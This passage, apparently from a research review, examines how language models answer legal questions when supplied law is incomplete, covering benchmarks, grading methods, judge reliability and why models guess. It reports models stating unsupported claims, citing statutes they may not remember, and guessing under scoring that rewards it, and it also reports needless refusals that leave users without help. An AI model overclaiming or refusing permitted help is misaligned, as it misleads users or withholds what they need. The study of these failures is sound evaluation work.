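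The incomplete selections are meant to lead the model to fill the gap. In the health example, one selection states that the applicant must pay the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the applicant, but not what that entitlement is. The model may answer that healthcare is free for all of them, which the text does not support.

A judge model then grades each part of the question separately. If the text does not cover a part, the tested model passes only if it makes no claim about it, whether it points out the gap or skips the part. Hedged claims count as claims, and so do true claims based on what the model learned in training. If the text does cover a part, the judge distinguishes answers that stay within the text from those that add something unsupported.

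Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B five times on each case. He used two prompts, one with an extra sentence telling the model to answer only from the supplied text and to say which parts of the question the text did not cover.

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5: without / with the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: without / with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported-answer rate (uncovered parts) | 71% / 0% | 90% / 6% |
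| Answered, with an unsupported claim added (covered parts) | 25% / 2% | 26% / 8% |
| Needless-decline rate (covered parts) | 0% / 0% | 1% / 7% |

Adding a one-sentence instruction removed nearly all the unsupported answers and caused few extra needless declines. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five scenarios. Resampling the cases gives a range of 55% to 86% for Haiku's 71% rate, but the instruction's effect is far too large to be due to chance.

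In the fire-safety test, four open models had a similar instruction and still answered about half of the questions they should have declined. The most likely reason is that Mohammadi's gaps are easier to see. He chose parts that rest on separate knowledge, so a text about tuition fees plainly leaves out living costs. In the fire-safety questions, the missing provision is needed for one step in answering a single question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* also cites a study by Setiawan in which an instruction to decline worked well on small models when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Regulation 29 is misleading on its own, so we should not expect a one-sentence instruction to protect the shopper with the made-to-measure desk from a wrong answer.

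Most of the remaining errors came from overstating the supplied text. For instance, where the text said that most degree programmes require an English score of 6.5, a model answered that the required score was 6.5. Similarly, a summary of regulation 27 that dropped the words "subject to" would turn a qualified right to cancel into an absolute one.

### Grading how complete the evidence is

Part-by-part scoring still treats each part as either covered or not. Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark instead uses five levels of evidence. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, one level is partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. Models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. Partial support and conflicting evidence are both common in law. A lawyer can often infer a rule from neighbouring provisions, and courts may disagree, as the Korean courts did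 about damages for late retirement pay.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* also tests SuffiCE, a training method meant to reduce models' overconfidence when they have most of the evidence. SuffiCE trains a model to estimate its chance of success on the same problem with different amounts of evidence. When the model had two of the three necessary pieces, the training cut its estimate from 0.71 to 0.16, much closer to its actual success rate. Training only on problems with complete evidence gave worse results on every measure. The problems were not legal, but a legal version could use sets of statutes with one provision removed at a time.

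### Choosing whether to answer, narrow, ask or warn

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring legal responses separately on whether the law supports each claim and whether the model chose a suitable kind of response.

They call the first "legal warrant". A claim is warranted if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is current and has the legal status that the response gives it. They check only consequential claims, meaning those whose truth could change what the user does.

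In one example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. They have 60, because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A response that cites the general 30-day limit in Rule 4(a)(1)(A) uses a real and relevant source but gets the deadline wrong.

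For the kind of response, Taranukhin and Shwartz list six acts, which a model can combine:

- answer the question
- narrow it to what the law supports
- ask for a missing fact
- warn about a likely and harmful mistake
- decline a particular conclusion
- correct a false assumption in the question

Their housing example shows why declining alone is a poor measure. A tenant writes that the landlord will not repair the heating and asks how many days there are to file a claim, without saying where the home is. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three responses:

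| Response | Are its claims warranted? | Is it a suitable response? |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant generally has 30 days | No | No |
| It cannot give legal advice about housing | Yes | No |
| The deadline depends on the location, lease, date of notice and forum; it offers to explain the usual steps for requesting repairs and asks for the location and date of notice | Yes | Yes |

A test that recorded only whether the model declined to state a deadline would give the last two responses the same score, even though the tenant would learn much more from the one that asks for the location.

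To score the acts, Taranukhin and Shwartz compare them with the ones experts chose, using F1. For a single response, this works out as:

F1 = 2 × (acts in both lists) ÷ (acts in the response + acts the experts chose)

Suppose the experts chose the actions narrow, ask and warn for the tenant. A response that only asks for the location scores 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.5. One that does all three but also states a 30-day deadline scores 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.86, even though it could cause the tenant to miss the real deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore add a veto that gives zero to any response stating an unsupported deadline or another high-risk claim as settled law.

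The veto needs clearer wording because it overlaps with another rule, which gives limited credit to a response that asks a useful question but also overclaims. A response that asks where the tenant lives and also states the 30-day deadline falls under both, with no stated order of priority.

Taranukhin and Shwartz also propose weighting claims by risk. If a response contains four harmless background statements and one wrong deadline, 20% of its claims are wrong. If the deadline counts five times as much as each of the other claims, the weighted error is 5 ÷ 9, or 56%. They set no weights themselves and propose that designers and legal reviewers agree on them in advance.

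Under this scheme, a good response to the shopper who supplied only regulations 29 and 30 would explain the general right to cancel and warn that an exception might apply. A model could score well by attaching the same warning to every answer, so the benchmark also needs questions where the ordinary rule is enough. Taranukhin and Shwartz include one such question, about an appeal between private parties, for which the correct answer is 30 days.

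Taranukhin and Shwartz's pilot has six prompts with three responses each, all written by hand, and tested no deployed model. All 18 responses passed the check that their sources existed and were relevant. According to the summary labels in the paper's appendix, 13 responses made only warranted claims, but only 7 were suitable. All six refusals were labelled warranted but unsuitable. These proportions don't measure how often models fail, because the responses were designed to illustrate the categories, but they do show that the scores for warrant and suitability can differ. Whether independent lawyers would assign the same labels is untested, and Taranukhin and Shwartz call for double annotation of real model outputs as the next step.

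### The cost of grading free text

Free text is closer to what people receive from a chatbot, and results from multiple-choice tests may not carry over to it. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade written legal answers, cites a study in which help from GPT-4 raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays.

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but a person has to read free text. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 expert hours, and their estimate covers only the sample responses supplied with the benchmark. Each new model produces new text to grade. If SG-LegalClarify's 19 models each answered all 1,860 scenarios once with web search and once without, they produced 70,680 responses. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 12,000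 hours.

Model graders make this practical, but experts still have to write the criteria. Nagl reports that each item in PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of practical legal tasks, took about three expert hours. At that rate, SG-LegalClarify's 1,100 questions would have taken about 3,300 hours. The time seems well spent, since Nagl finds that task-specific criteria improve agreement between model and human graders more than anything else does.

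Human graders are an imperfect standard. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. This difference matters when developers claim that a model grades as well as a lawyer. In one benchmark of legal research, model judges agreed with the majority of three attorneys slightly better than the attorneys agreed with one another. As Nagl points out, these two agreement rates are not directly comparable, because a majority is less erratic than one attorney.

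Model graders can also miss an error that ruins an answer. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a model gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The examination committee had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. A model grader could likewise give a high score to a clear, polite and well-organised response to the tenant that gives the wrong deadline.

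Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 and with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22. Most disagreements were about whether an answer had added an unsupported claim. He and the judges could easily tell whether the model had answered at all, which suggests that verdicts on that question are more trustworthy than verdicts on unsupported claims.

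Replacing Haiku with Sonnet as the judge changed some results substantially. Among answers written without the instruction to stay within the text, the share of Haiku's covered answers with an added claim rose from 25% to 56%, and Llama's from 26% to 41%. Haiku's lead of 10 percentage points over Llama in the share of parts handled correctly disappeared. With Sonnet as judge, the instruction still cut the unsupported-answer rate from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

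Standard automatic measures are unsuitable for this task. Mohammadi tried RAGAS faithfulness, which calculates the share of a response's statements that the supplied text supports. It flagged all 20 responses he tested, including five he had judged free of unsupported claims, because it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A benchmark that used it here would penalise models for admitting that information is missing.

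By the same reasoning, SG-LegalClarify's figures on whether models asked a question are probably more reliable than its scores for legal quality, because a question is easy to spot. Deciding whether that question covers a missing fact takes more judgement. Scale AI chose its three judge models by comparing them with human experts but has not published how closely the judges and experts agreed. If the public release includes graded responses, lawyers could mark a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts and measure agreement separately for questions asked, facts covered and conclusions reached.

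## Why models answer when information is missing

A model that answers without enough legal information either failed to detect the gap or detected it and answered anyway. Legal benchmarks seldom show which, because most score only the final response. Most experiments on the causes use mathematics, science or general-knowledge questions, so they provide indirect evidence about law. The main exception is an audit of Taiwanese bar-examination questions.

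### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two failures separately. They gave two reasoning models questions in mathematics, science, history and medicine, but not law. Some of the questions lacked a necessary condition. In one problem of this kind, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question is how many are left. The problem doesn't give the total number of slices. A model might write that the total is missing, but then assume 12 and answer "three".

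A separate language model read each response and judged whether the reasoning mentioned the missing condition and whether the final answer declined. Its verdicts matched human labels about 96% of the time. Gu and colleagues then calculated how often a model declined once it had noticed a gap:

abstention at detection = share of unanswerable questions declined ÷ share where the model noticed the gap

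This formula assumes that a model never declines without noticing the gap, which a manual check of 200 declined answers supported.

| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Declined | Declined once it had noticed | Needless-decline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 0% |
| The same, told to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 0.4% |
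| The same, after Judge-Then-Solve training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0% |
| The same, told to check for missing information | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| The same, after Judge-Then-Solve training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 5.3% |

Without help, both models answered about 60% of the questions on which they had noticed a gap. But they more often answered without noticing the gap. Qwen answered 79% of the unanswerable questions, and it had noticed the gap in only about two-fifths of the questions it answered. DeepSeek had noticed it in a third of the questions it answered.

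Some of what looks like noticing missing information may also be routine hesitation. *AbstentionBench* found that counting doubts in a model's reasoning as declining to answer produced more false alarms, particularly for a model trained to question itself. Gu and colleagues' detection rate covers only unanswerable questions, so it does not show how often the models raised the same doubts about answerable ones.

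Judge-Then-Solve, a proposed remedy, trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before solving it. The model lists what the question supplies, checks whether anything is missing and writes a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and decline. Training began with 1,091 worked examples. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model earned a point for answering correctly or correctly declining to answer, and lost one for declining needlessly. It could also earn points for keeping to the format and for acting on its own verdict.

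After this training, both models declined almost every time they identified a gap. The format partly guarantees that result, since the only step left after writing "unanswerable" is to decline. Qwen identified no more gaps than it did with the prompt alone, and it needlessly declined more often. Its d′ for distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions works out at about 2.7 with the prompt and 2.2 after the training, while DeepSeek's is 2.7 and 2.6. Compared with a simple instruction to check, the training seems to have made the models more likely to decline but no better at distinguishing when they should. These values are rough, because d′ is sensitive to small changes when a rate is near zero, and Gu and colleagues ran each training set-up only once.

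Separating the check from the decision also helped in the Colorado unemployment cases, where the material was legal.

### What training teaches a model to do

AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta released in June 2025, provides the main evidence that training can make models worse at declining to answer. Its 20 datasets, none of which covers law, contain more than 35,000 questions, including some with false premises, unknown answers, outdated information or missing context.

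The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning versions declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They were worse at declining even in mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning training concentrates on. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it declined unanswerable questions no more often, and sometimes less often. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they varied its reasoning effort, as did the models in CALRK-Bench.

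On average, model size made almost no difference to how often Llama 3.1 declined to answer. The versions compared had 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the 24% figure is based on only two pairs.

To find out which part of training leads models to answer unanswerable questions, the researchers also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The first stage trains the model to imitate example responses, the second uses comparisons between better and worse responses, and the third rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. The first two stages made the model decline more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, and the third made it decline less often.

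For questions with missing context, the kind most like a missing statute, the model's tendency to decline instead dropped sharply in the first stage, before any training on verified answers. The researchers suggest this happened because the example responses contained too few questions of this kind. The fire-safety models also declined less after extra training only on predicting legal text. A model can evidently become less likely to decline without being rewarded for guessing.

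Results from 2026 confirm the effect of reasoning training and show that it can be reversed. Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same weakness in reasoning models on non-legal questions. They also asked people to sort a sample of the questions into answerable and unanswerable. The 83 participants whose results were included did better than the reasoning models, but they too recognised answerable mathematics questions more reliably than unanswerable ones.

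They then trained four reasoning models with a reward that counted declining as the right response to an unanswerable question. All four declined such questions more often, while their accuracy on answerable ones fell by only about two percentage points. Their reasoning on unanswerable questions barely shortened, from an average of 1,261 tokens to 1,170, so long reasoning by itself cannot be the main problem. Gu and colleagues got a similar result using a comparable reward without the Judge-Then-Solve format. Qwen went from declining 21.1% of unanswerable questions to declining 63.6%, and it declined only 1% of complete ones.

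Reasoning can help when the prompt tells the model to consider whether to answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), three models that read both images and text almost never declined unanswerable questions under an ordinary prompt. When prompted to reason step by step and given an instruction about abstaining, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly declined 62.8% of them on one dataset and 82.8% on another.

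### When guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Their argument is general, and they do not test it on legal questions.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than declining. On a yes/no question such as the shopper's, guessing at random earns half a point on average.

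A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, then:

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p)L

Answering beats declining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the result for a model that is 60% likely to be right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Minimum chance of being right for answering to pay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
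| 0 | 0.6 | Above 0% | Answer |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% | Answer |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% | Decline |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% | Decline |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth may give some credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model guess less can appear to make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues add that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because these benchmarks still reward guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

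Kalai and colleagues' calculation correctly shows that guessing raises scores, but not that scoring made models guess. It also does not apply to tests in which "cannot be determined" is an option. In the fire-safety benchmark, declining to answer earned full credit when a document was missing, yet four of the five models still answered about half the time. Their argument explains this result only if models that learned to guess during development keep guessing on tests that do not reward it.

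An experiment in the paper's later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), bears on this assumption. It gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models declined more often when the rule favoured declining more strongly, but not often enough. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, this means that fewer than 75% of each model's attempted answers were right.

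The researchers then had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed, which improved the scores under every penalty. Disagreement was evidently a useful sign of uncertainty that the models' single answers had not fully reflected. With ordinary grading and no stated rule, the same method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

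Other researchers accept the incentive but doubt that it is the whole cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats grading as amplifying errors that have other causes. It points out that people who rate responses during training often prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one, so a model could learn to guess confidently even if every benchmark gave credit for declining to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the grading and rater-preference arguments alongside a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will produce false output on some inputs. That proof does little to explain the legal results, because choosing "cannot be determined" from a list requires no impossible computation.

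In the Tülu results, training on comparisons between responses generally made the model more willing to decline, while rewarding verified answers made it less willing. This favours Kalai and colleagues' explanation, which is based on grading, over the one based on raters' preferences, though the evidence comes from only one series of models. Neither explanation accounts for the sharp drop on questions with missing context, which occurred when the model was trained to imitate examples.

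### Citing statutes from memory

For the audit reported in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (August 2026), Liao, who works at Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, gave four models 238 multiple-choice questions from the country's bar examinations. Each question has a verified answer and a legal provision that governs it.

In one test, reported only for civil law, Liao gave a model an article number and asked for the full text. The model was told to mark any wording it was unsure of, to say so if it did not remember the provision, and not to guess. In another test, models read the facts of a case and named up to three provisions that might govern it. Liao also had models answer the examination questions with step-by-step reasoning, without asking for citations, and then repeated this with an added sentence in the prompt allowing them to omit article numbers they were unsure of.

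| Model | Admitted uncertainty when reciting | Named the governing provision | Cited an article without being asked | Cited an article when told it could leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.3% | 6.8% | 70.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 5.1% | 79.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 6.8% | 89.7% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 10.2% | 42.4% | 96.4% | 57.3% |

Two of the models almost always admitted uncertainty and two rarely did, although all had the same permission to do so. Liao did not check whether the recited text was accurate, so these figures do not show that Gemma's confidence was misplaced. That confidence looks doubtful because Gemma seldom named the governing provision from the facts, but reciting an article from its number is a different task. GPT-4o-mini admitted uncertainty 100% of the time, which does not show good judgement either, because a model that always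 does so is not separating what it knows from what it doesn't.

When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini gave responses that expressed uncertainty about every civil provision, yet about nine out of ten of its ordinary answers cited articles. Liao calls this the "Admission Paradox". Gu and colleagues found a similar mismatch, but theirs was between an answer and the reasoning behind it rather than between responses in separate tests.

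The last column suggests that models cite provisions they may not remember largely out of habit, because legal answers usually name an article. One permissive sentence cut the citation rate to about 5% for three of the models, while their accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point. On one item governed by Article 1146 of the Civil Code, Gemma chose the right option in all five runs but never cited that article. It gave 15 citations to other articles, and most pairs of runs had none in common.

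Liao's audit shows that a model can produce the usual parts of a legal answer without reliably remembering the law behind them. This is a plausible reason why models also fill gaps in supplied law, but the audit supplied no statutes, so it did not test that explanation. Its strict matching may count some relevant alternative provisions as misses, and the models it tested are not the strongest available.

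### How often current models guess

Newer models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, most of them outside law. Its main score penalises wrong answers, to remove the incentive to attempt everything. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

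In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, guessed on 51% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The firm's list of results, *All evaluations*, gave a rate of 12% for G9v3-3B, a small model.

The rate can fall quickly between models from the same company. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, and Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra's improvement came with no loss of accuracy. A model can therefore know more without having a high rate. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the firm's list, 1%, which it can achieve by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know.

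These figures are only indirect evidence about incomplete law. AA-Omniscience supplies no documents, so it tests whether a model recognises the limits of its own memory, whereas the shopper's question tests whether it recognises the limits of a text that appears to give a complete rule. Supplying a text can also change how a model behaves, perhaps because the model relies on the text instead of its memory. Google's small Gemma model, for example, gave far more wrong answers with insufficient documents than with none. Rerunning AA-Omniscience with a related but inadequate document in each prompt would show whether models that seldom guess from memory stay as cautious.
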